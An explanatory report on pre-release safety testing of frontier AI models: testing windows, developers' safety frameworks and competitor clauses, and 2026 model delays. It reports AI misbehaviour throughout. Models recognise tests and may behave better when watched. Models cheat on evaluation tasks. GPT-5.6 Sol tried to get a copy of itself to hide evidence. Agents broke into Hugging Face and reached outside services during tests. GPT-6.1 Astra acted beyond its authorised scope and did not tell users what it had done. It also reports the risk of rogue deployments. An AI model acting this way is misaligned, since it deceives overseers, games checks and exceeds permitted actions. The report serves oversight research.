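Developers often leave the length of the testing window out of their reports. Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* is the fullest list of the lengths they have disclosed, and it quotes system cards and testers' own reports. Chen drafted it with an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, and then spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong. His figures match the original documents for Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic's *System Card*, 2026), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (METR's report) and GPT-4.5 (METR's newsletter). The other entries below rely on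 his quotations.

| Model and release | Outside tester | Time before release | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Invited experts | Not stated; recruiting began about seven months earlier | Chen |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Several groups | "A number of weeks" | Chen |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 12 days | Chen |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Chen |
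| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week of work | Chen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Chen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | First access four weeks before release; three weeks of work | Chen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute; Apollo | Less than a week each | Chen |
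| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 10 days from first access to draft report | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days | Chen |

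These windows are short and uneven, with no steady decline. METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from a week for GPT-4.5 to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to under two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR considered a small step beyond GPT-5. The UK institute had less than a week with one Anthropic model, eight days with the next and three working days with the one after that. The last drop is large, but three models are too few to establish a trend. The GPT-4 entry isn't a fair starting point either, because it is measured from when OpenAI began recruiting experts, and OpenAI didn't report in its system card how long the experts had the model.

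The record is thinner for later models. METR (2026) lists the kinds of access OpenAI gave it to GPT-5.6 Sol, released that June, but not how long the access lasted. The list of evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* gives a date for Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September 2026, but not how long the evaluation lasted. It has no entry for GPT-6 Astra.

### "Days" for o3, and OpenAI's reply

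In April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released o3, the *Financial Times* reported that testers had only days to evaluate it, compared with six months for GPT-4. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, people involved described less thorough tests and too few resources, and sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one current tester called the change "reckless". A person who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

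If this account is right, testers with only one week to test GPT-4 would have missed these capabilities. But the account comes from one anonymous person, and testers who know from GPT-4 where to look may find the same capabilities in a later model much sooner.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A former employee had criticised the company's testing of "checkpoints", versions of a model saved before training is finished, as bad practice. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released.

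The contrast between six months and a few days probably overstates the change. The six months seem to cover all the testing of GPT-4, whereas "days" describes the time some individual testers had with o3. METR had at least 15 days with o3, and outside red-teaming of GPT-4o began about ten weeks before its launch. Still, METR said it evaluated o3 in a "relatively short time", according to Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR used only simple software to help the model work through tasks, and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores.

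### What testers said in 2026

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers also often had to share a single connection to the model, with a cap on usage. A tester who reaches the cap on the second day of a five-day window may spend much of the remaining time waiting, so the number of days alone can make access look better than it was.

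Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these problems to testers' dependence on developers. He told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". A tester who complains publicly about having too little time risks losing future access. Testers are therefore likely to complain anonymously even if the problem is common, which makes it hard to tell how common it is.

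Under METR's agreements with OpenAI, the company's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says both sides understood the review as a check for confidential information, and that the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight. METR takes no payment for this work, though developers give it free use of their models.

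### Claude Opus 4.6: three days, and no verdict

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. The UK institute had spent three working days testing whether an early version would sabotage AI safety research if a developer used it internally. It found no case of sabotage, according to Anthropic's system card.

The institute also found a reason to treat that result with caution. When shown two conversations and asked which was a test, Opus 4.6 chose correctly 80 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for Opus 4.5 (guessing would give 50). Yet it mentioned that it might be under evaluation in only 2.3 per cent of the sabotage test conversations, compared with 11 per cent for Opus 4.5. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use, and testers can't rely on its output to reveal that it has recognised one. The institute acknowledged that it had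 tried only a limited number of scenarios, and that a model might commit sabotage very rarely or only when confident of going undetected.

Apollo Research received one version of the model on 24 January and another on 26 January. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model often said it thought it was being tested. The institute saw this much less often, perhaps because it used different scenarios. Apollo concluded that learning much about how the model would behave outside a test would require substantial further experiments, which would take a long time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. In a statement written with Anthropic, it said its work should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as its developer intends.

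Anthropic released the model 12 days after Apollo first received it. When Frances Kelsey found gaps in the application for thalidomide, the drug stayed off the market while the company tried to fill them. Apollo's lack of a conclusion did not hold up the model's release in the same way. Anthropic relied mainly on its own assessment, which covered several versions of the model during training. It deserves some credit for printing Apollo's statement, since it could have left an inconclusive test out of the system card.

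Anthropic's own staff were also "under time pressure" when they used Opus 4.6 to find and fix faults in the software that tested it and to analyse the results. The company thinks the risk was small, because it found no sign that the model had dangerous goals. But it warns that as models improve and schedules stay tight, staff may accept changes to the tests that they don't fully understand.

### Which tests take time

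OpenAI's reply about automation is right for tests made up of fixed tasks, as METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows. METR first received the model on 4 November 2025. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. It sent OpenAI a draft report two days later. Nearly all the results in the final report, published on 19 November, came after the warning. Software can run 170 tasks at once, so METR could repeat in days work that would have taken people months.

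Someone still has to check how the model got its answers. METR's software flagged 27 of 385 attempts by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as possible cheating, and staff who read them decided that 14 were cheating. Counting those 14 as failures reduced the model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, from about 3 hours 50 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person.

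Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol made METR's measurement of its time horizon almost useless. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. It relied partly on test scores that OpenAI had supplied to judge that the model was not far ahead of others. With more days, METR might have been able to rewrite the tasks to prevent cheating, but running the same tasks again would not have helped.

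Finding the most a model can do also takes repeated attempts. A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, or that the tester gave it poor instructions or tools. After its short evaluation of o1-preview in 2024, METR could not confidently set an upper limit on what the model could do. Small changes to the supporting software had raised the model's scores, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with experimental software as with the usual set-up. A tester who stops after a week may therefore report a model as safer than it is.

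OpenAI had promised a more demanding version of this kind of test. It would train a copy of a model on data about topics such as biological weapons, to learn how much help a determined criminal might get from it. That requires custom data and outside experts. According to The Decoder, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models.

Trials with people are the hardest tests to shorten. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could help someone make a dangerous virus by asking experts with doctorates to write out the laboratory steps with the model's help, then counting the critical errors in their plans. Such trials take longer than automated tests, so the company ran them on an earlier version of the model and used automated scores to check that the released version was similar.

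| Model helping the experts | Time allowed | Average critical errors (of 18 possible) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 |

Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its next danger level, which it had set at an average of fewer than 1.8 errors, because the plans still had well above that number. The comparison between models is much less clear, because the errors fell each time the experts had an extra day. The scores suggest that Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, but the experts may instead have needed the fourth day. Anthropic acknowledges that the difference in time may explain some of the gap.

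These slow trials have become more important as models outgrow the fast tests. Anthropic says Opus 4.6 largely "saturated" its automated tests for this danger level, scoring so well that the tests could no longer rule much out, so the company relied mainly on trials with people and on expert red-teaming. In computer security, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes David Slater, co-founder of the testing company Armadin, whose AI agents surpassed every public benchmark within four weeks. He wants tests that resemble real company networks, but such tests take longer to build and run.

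New tests can be expensive as well as slow to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. He said that to build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. Giving testers more time with a model may add little if nobody has paid for the tests beforehand.

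### Twenty business days

Two documents from 2025 suggest how long testers should have. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluation methods and serious risks. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, says at least 20 business days are often necessary for a substantially new system, according to Chen.

Most windows in the table are far shorter than the yardstick of 20 business days. The UK institute had three working days with Opus 4.6, or 15 per cent of that. The eight-day windows for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5 each contained six weekdays. The GPT-5 window comes closest. METR gained access on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the release on 7 August, but it shared its preliminary results on 1 August, its 17th weekday with the model.

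The 20-day yardstick suits some tests better than others. A small update to a familiar model may need less time, while Apollo might have needed more to design its experiments for Opus 4.6. Testers could also get less done in 20 days on a shared connection with a low usage cap than in one week of unrestricted use.

A developer can allow 20 business days for outside testing without losing a full four weeks of its lead if it gives testers an early version while it completes its own checks. COVID-19 vaccine makers similarly ran some stages of development at the same time. The drawback is that the testers may examine a model that differs from the one released. After testing an early version of Opus 4.6, the UK institute confirmed that its findings seemed to hold for the final model, so a short second check may be enough if little has changed.

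### Whether tests before release come too late

Some evaluators think testing should not concentrate on the weeks before a launch. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, wrote in a post that Axios quotes, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He argued that a capable model with bad aims would do damage before then, during training or the developer's own tests. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports his argument, since OpenAI's agents carried it out during a safety test.

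In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR was most concerned that AI systems might greatly speed up AI research, or might copy themselves and keep running beyond human control. Both can happen before a model goes on sale, so METR estimated how capable this model was and how capable OpenAI's models might become over the following six months.

In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had another reason to want deep access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI had told METR about internal incidents in which the model misbehaved, including attempts to instruct another copy of itself to hide the evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported these incidents. But if a later model shows fewer such problems, it may have improved or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR says the usual tests before release cannot determine which, and that finding out requires this deeper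 access.

In November 2025, METR (2025) announced that it would regularly assess whole companies instead of focusing on single models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the first results, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running without human knowledge. It has since proposed that developers share evidence on internal incidents, on whether their agents could do serious harm undetected, and on how much AI is speeding up their research. Plans to place evaluators inside firms follow the same reasoning.

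Regular reviews also partly avoid the conflict over testing time. They don't hold up a launch, so testers can investigate something odd without costing the developer sales. But they may come too late to change a model before its release. METR's *Featured Research* lists its review of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk under 12 March 2026, five weeks after the model went on sale.

Testing before release remains necessary for harms that depend on outsiders using the model. An outsider who wants help with a virus or a cyberattack usually can't get it from a model that only the developer's staff can use, unless they steal the model. The safeguards against such misuse may change until shortly before launch, so a tester who examined the model during training may not have seen the final ones.

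## AI safety promises that depend on what rivals do

When a test before release reveals a danger, the developer decides what to do. Developers have promised in their safety frameworks to hold a model back until its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic made the first such promise in 2023 and said that rivals' behaviour would not excuse breaking it. Anthropic and OpenAI have since adopted terms that let them do less if other companies are less careful.

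### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous germs. A model reached level 3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic would not release such a model until experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, the company would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

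Anthropic wrote in a footnote that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." It made one exception. In an "extreme emergency," such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe through reckless AI development, Anthropic could loosen its rules after consulting governments.

In October 2024, Anthropic added a broader exception, also in a footnote. If another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, since it would be adding little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. The opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

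Anthropic also made smaller changes. In its log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of tests three days late in 2024, and that it then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. In May 2025 it narrowed its level 3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. Both changes may have been sensible, but they show that a company can easily revise its own rule just before the rule becomes hard to meet.

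### What Anthropic promises now

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause. An appendix on competitors in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out when the company will delay a "highly capable" model. For now, "highly capable" means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
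| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
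| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic makes no promise to delay when the race is close and at least one competitor is careless. That situation may be common. The lead in Epoch AI's index has typically lasted about seven weeks, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody is close behind.

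Some of Anthropic's other commitments don't depend on rivals. It will keep its existing protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons, and publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it goes ahead with a model largely because other companies' models are just as dangerous, its board and the trust that elects most of the board must both approve. In April 2026 the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it chooses, but the clarification doesn't add any obligation to do so.

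Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the world could become less safe if only careful companies paused. In that case, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened its case for asking governments and other companies to act. Governments had moved slowly, and a single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

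Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is plausible but incomplete. Anthropic treats its rivals' pace as fixed, although its own releases are part of what makes them hurry. If it paused, they would have less reason to cut their testing short. But they might use the time to take its customers and staff, and nobody knows which effect would be larger. Anthropic also has a financial interest in concluding that it should keep going.

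Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, says the policy had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That description fits the versions from October 2024 onwards better than the 2023 version, which had a narrow exception for emergencies. But Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that people could easily think the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

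### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI had adopted its own exception ten months earlier. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for models that reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, and also during development for those that reach "Critical" capability. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

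OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information to prove that it is. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had said that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted them.

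Rivals' behaviour also affects OpenAI's ordinary decisions, because its Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The special conditions for lowering requirements don't apply to that judgement, but OpenAI does commit to publishing its reasons for releasing a model, with redactions where necessary.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the adjustment clause as soon as it appeared. Others thought the framework was weak even without the clause. Coggins and five co-authors (2025) argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* that the text permits far more than it appears to. Another critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work. If the framework's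 term "sufficiently" has no fixed meaning, OpenAI may be able to relax its safeguards without invoking the clause.

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. It is unclear whether the adjustment clause will survive. OpenAI was still using the April 2025 version, which contains the clause, on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had written in that version that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

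### When one company's retreat releases another

In a hypothetical example, safeguards are scored from 0 to 10. Two companies with OpenAI's clause both require a score of 8, and a third releases a dangerous model with a score of 3. Each of the first two may then drop to just above 3 if it judges that this would add little to the overall risk. They can't keep undercutting each other, because each has to stay above the company it is responding to. But the least careful company now sets the minimum for the other two, and a newcomer with a score of 1 could lower it again.

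The condition about overall risk offers limited protection. The more dangerous other companies' models are, the less difference any one company seems to make. If five companies each decide that they would add only 5 per cent to the existing risk, together they add 25 per cent.

A company could also lower its safeguards because it wrongly believes a rival has done so. If each of five companies had an independent 10 per cent chance of making this mistake in a given year, the chance that at least one would make it would be 41 per cent. Once that company lowered its safeguards, the others would have a real reduction to respond to.

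Conditional promises can also discourage a company from being the first to skip tests. In the earlier two-firm example, a firm that skips its tests while its rival completes them gains 26 on that release. If the rival then skips its tests on every later release, the first firm earns 4 less each time than if both had kept testing. It loses overall if it expects at least seven more releases. AI developers release models often enough for the threat of retaliation to matter, provided that rivals notice quickly. But if a firm did retaliate by skipping tests, outsiders would bear most of the harm.

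The companies themselves decide whether a rival has moved first. OpenAI's leaders decide after advice from the Safety Advisory Group. At Anthropic, the decision falls mainly to the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy. All of them have a stake in the answer, and much of the evidence about a rival's safeguards is confidential.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies lead to opposite results when the evidence about rivals is unclear. OpenAI must confirm a rival's lapse before it can relax its requirements, so they stay in place while it is unsure. Anthropic promises to delay only if it has good evidence that it is well ahead or that its competitors are careful, so it can continue without that evidence. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

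### Two late safety reports

System cards are one of the few public ways for a developer to learn how carefully a rival has tested a model. In 2025 Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both released leading models without one. Both had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to assess the risks of their most advanced models before release and to be open about how they did so. Google had also promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on significant new models.

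Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. It told the news site TechCrunch that it had tested the model for safety, but had not published a model card because the release was "experimental". Within a week, however, anyone could use the model for free. Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and added more detail on 28 April.

In an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI in August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise. They argued that calling a publicly available model experimental did not release the company from its obligations. Google told *Time* magazine that it was meeting its public commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute. Google's reply addressed whether it had tested the model, but the signatories' main complaint was that the public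 had to wait for the results.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no system card at all. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless", though he acknowledged that other developers' practices had problems too. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Both worked for competitors, and OpenAI's own full system card for GPT-4o had appeared 87 days after that model's launch. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but it had not published the results.

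On 20 August, six weeks after launching Grok 4, xAI published a model card for it and the revision of its draft safety framework that it had promised by May. According to the card, the model outscored human experts on tests of practical biology and had filters meant to block requests about biological and chemical weapons. Until then, rivals had no official results from which to judge whether Grok 4 had dangerous capabilities or adequate safeguards. OpenAI would have needed such information to apply its clause, and Anthropic would need it to know whether its competitors were careful.

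### Whether a weaker promise can be worth more

A company may abandon a promise that is too hard to keep when it matters most, so a more modest promise could prevent more harm. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an unconditional pause would prevent 100 units of harm, but the company has only a 10 per cent chance of going through with it. The promise would then prevent 10 units on average. A limited delay that would prevent 30 units and has a 60 per cent chance of happening would prevent 18 on average. But if the conditions for the limited delay hold in only a third of dangerous situations, that average falls to 6. The case for Anthropic's new policy therefore depends heavily on how often the company would be clearly ahead or have careful competitors.

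Anthropic's record somewhat supports the idea that companies keep promises they can afford. It put its level 3 safeguards into effect in May 2025 and says the cost was reasonable. Later safeguards may be more expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent, which a rival could avoid by not monitoring its models in the same way.

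A promise that is hard to keep can also discourage honesty. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Merck had a similar reason to avoid a heart trial of Vioxx. Anthropic's new policy weakens this incentive and requires the company to acknowledge when it thinks its models pose significant risks, even if it releases them anyway.

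But a promise to pause is most useful when keeping it would mean a large loss, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before a rival had tested it. Other companies now have less reason to believe that Anthropic would accept such a loss for safety, and so less reason to risk one themselves. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, blames the developers for the race. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, he argues that it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic prefers a similar remedy. It writes in its new policy that third parties should probably decide, for all leading developers, whose safety arguments are good enough.

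## AI models held back in 2026, and proposals for common limits

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models or training runs that would probably have earned them money. They chose most of these delays themselves, but the US government ordered one and requested another.

| Model or work | Who decided | Length of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos, public release | Anthropic | February to June |
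| Claude Fable 5, three days after its release | US Commerce Department | 12 June to 1 July |
| GPT-5.6, wider release | OpenAI, at the White House's request | From 26 June, probably a few weeks |
| OpenAI's training of its newest models | OpenAI | Two weeks in the summer, and again from September |
| Anthropic's training of unreleased models | Anthropic | Several weeks in the summer |
| GPT-6 Astra, parts of its development | OpenAI | From 7 August; release began on 3 September |
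| GPT-6.1 Astra, public release | OpenAI | Open-ended, from September |
| Anthropic's next model, first stage of training | Anthropic | At least six weeks, from November to January |

### Delays that the US government ordered or requested

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and offered a version without its safeguards, Mythos 5, only to trusted organisations. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the US government banned both for non-US citizens three days later because it was worried that the models could be used in cyberattacks. The Commerce Department imposed the ban through export controls, which limit what foreigners may obtain, rather than through a law on AI safety. Anthropic could not tell which users were citizens, so it cut off access for everyone.

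Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, that let Fable 5 search for weaknesses in software. Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow" and said that other public models gave just as much help. If so, the order may have sent customers elsewhere without making anyone safer. But Anthropic had an interest in saying this, and there was something to fix, since the company built a system to detect and block such attempts before the government lifted the ban on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days offline. The order covered only Anthropic's newest models, so customers could still use older versions of Claude, which probably limited the lost sales.

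The government soon asked OpenAI, the rival best placed to profit, to limit a release too. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that two White House offices asked the company to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners. A source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. This was the first time the US government had asked a developer to restrict a model before launch.

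OpenAI complied and began a limited preview on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" and he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. By late July, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) was describing the model as newly released. OpenAI could in principle have refused, but the government had just forced a competitor's model offline.

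Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted some government testing and objected mainly to its unpredictability. Anthropic asked for a "shared industry framework" for judging how serious a jailbreak is, and OpenAI asked for a repeatable process. Unlike a drug company, an AI developer in June 2026 couldn't know whether a competitor with a similar model would have to wait as long.

### Delays that the developers chose

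#### Claude Mythos

On 7 April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). It gave a preview version to selected organisations, but the public had to wait until June, when it released Fable 5. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had held Mythos back since February and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post that quotes him, adds that an unauthorised group reached the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

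The timing of GPT-5.6 supports Amodei's estimate. OpenAI gave its first outside partners access to this comparable model only 17 days after Fable 5's release, so a public release in February might have put Anthropic about four months ahead. But Anthropic could use Mythos in its own research while it waited, so the delay probably hurt its sales and reputation more than its progress on later models.

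#### OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6 Astra

During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, on the models it planned to release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. The company says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it doesn't give a figure.

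On 7 August OpenAI also announced that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. As its safety framework required, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. Astra had played no part in the July attack (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* questioned whether the pause would hold under commercial pressure.

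OpenAI began releasing Astra less than four weeks later, after strengthening its monitoring. It had never announced a launch date, so outsiders can't tell how long the release was delayed. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company conceded its limits on Astra's cybersecurity functions would stop some agencies and businesses from finding weaknesses in their own systems.

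When OpenAI announced its training pause, Anthropic told Axios that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents reported in late July. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in one of them, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The two companies had no agreement to stop together, but because both paused that summer, neither had much chance to pull ahead.

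OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that linked the pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent in training reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI later said the pause had come at a "real competitive cost", but again gave no figure.

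#### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Jain said that a model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle gets more work done but may do things that nobody has authorised. GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely than earlier models to give up.

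In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o because users liked it, although some expert testers felt uneasy about it. This time it held back a model whose persistence many customers would probably have valued. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, so the company gave up an improvement rather than its main product.

Competitors kept releasing models. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. Of the large developers, Google had the clearest opportunity to benefit from the autumn delays, but that ranking doesn't show how many customers switched to Google.

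#### Anthropic's next model

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

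Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers. It has moved dozens of engineers from work on model capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei acknowledges they will make up for some of the lost time.

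The cost will appear in 2027, when the model would otherwise have gone on sale. If a month's delay lowers quarterly revenue by at most about $1.8 billion, the rough limit calculated earlier from Anthropic's growth, six weeks would lower it by at most about $2.7 billion. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, so a six-week delay may lose about as much technical progress as a 12-week delay would have in 2025.

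Anthropic now also waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable ones. Safety work is exempt. The wait briefly suspends the advantage a developer gets from using an unreleased model to build the next one. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait longer. Anthropic has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

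### Publicity, timing and continued sales

Outsiders have only Anthropic's word for both the original November date and the new one. *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this objection and also notes the announcement's timing relative to the company's share sale. Anthropic raised $81 billion in an offering that ended with its stock market debut on 19 November. Amodei published his essay 11 days later, and the shares rose 15.9 per cent that day.

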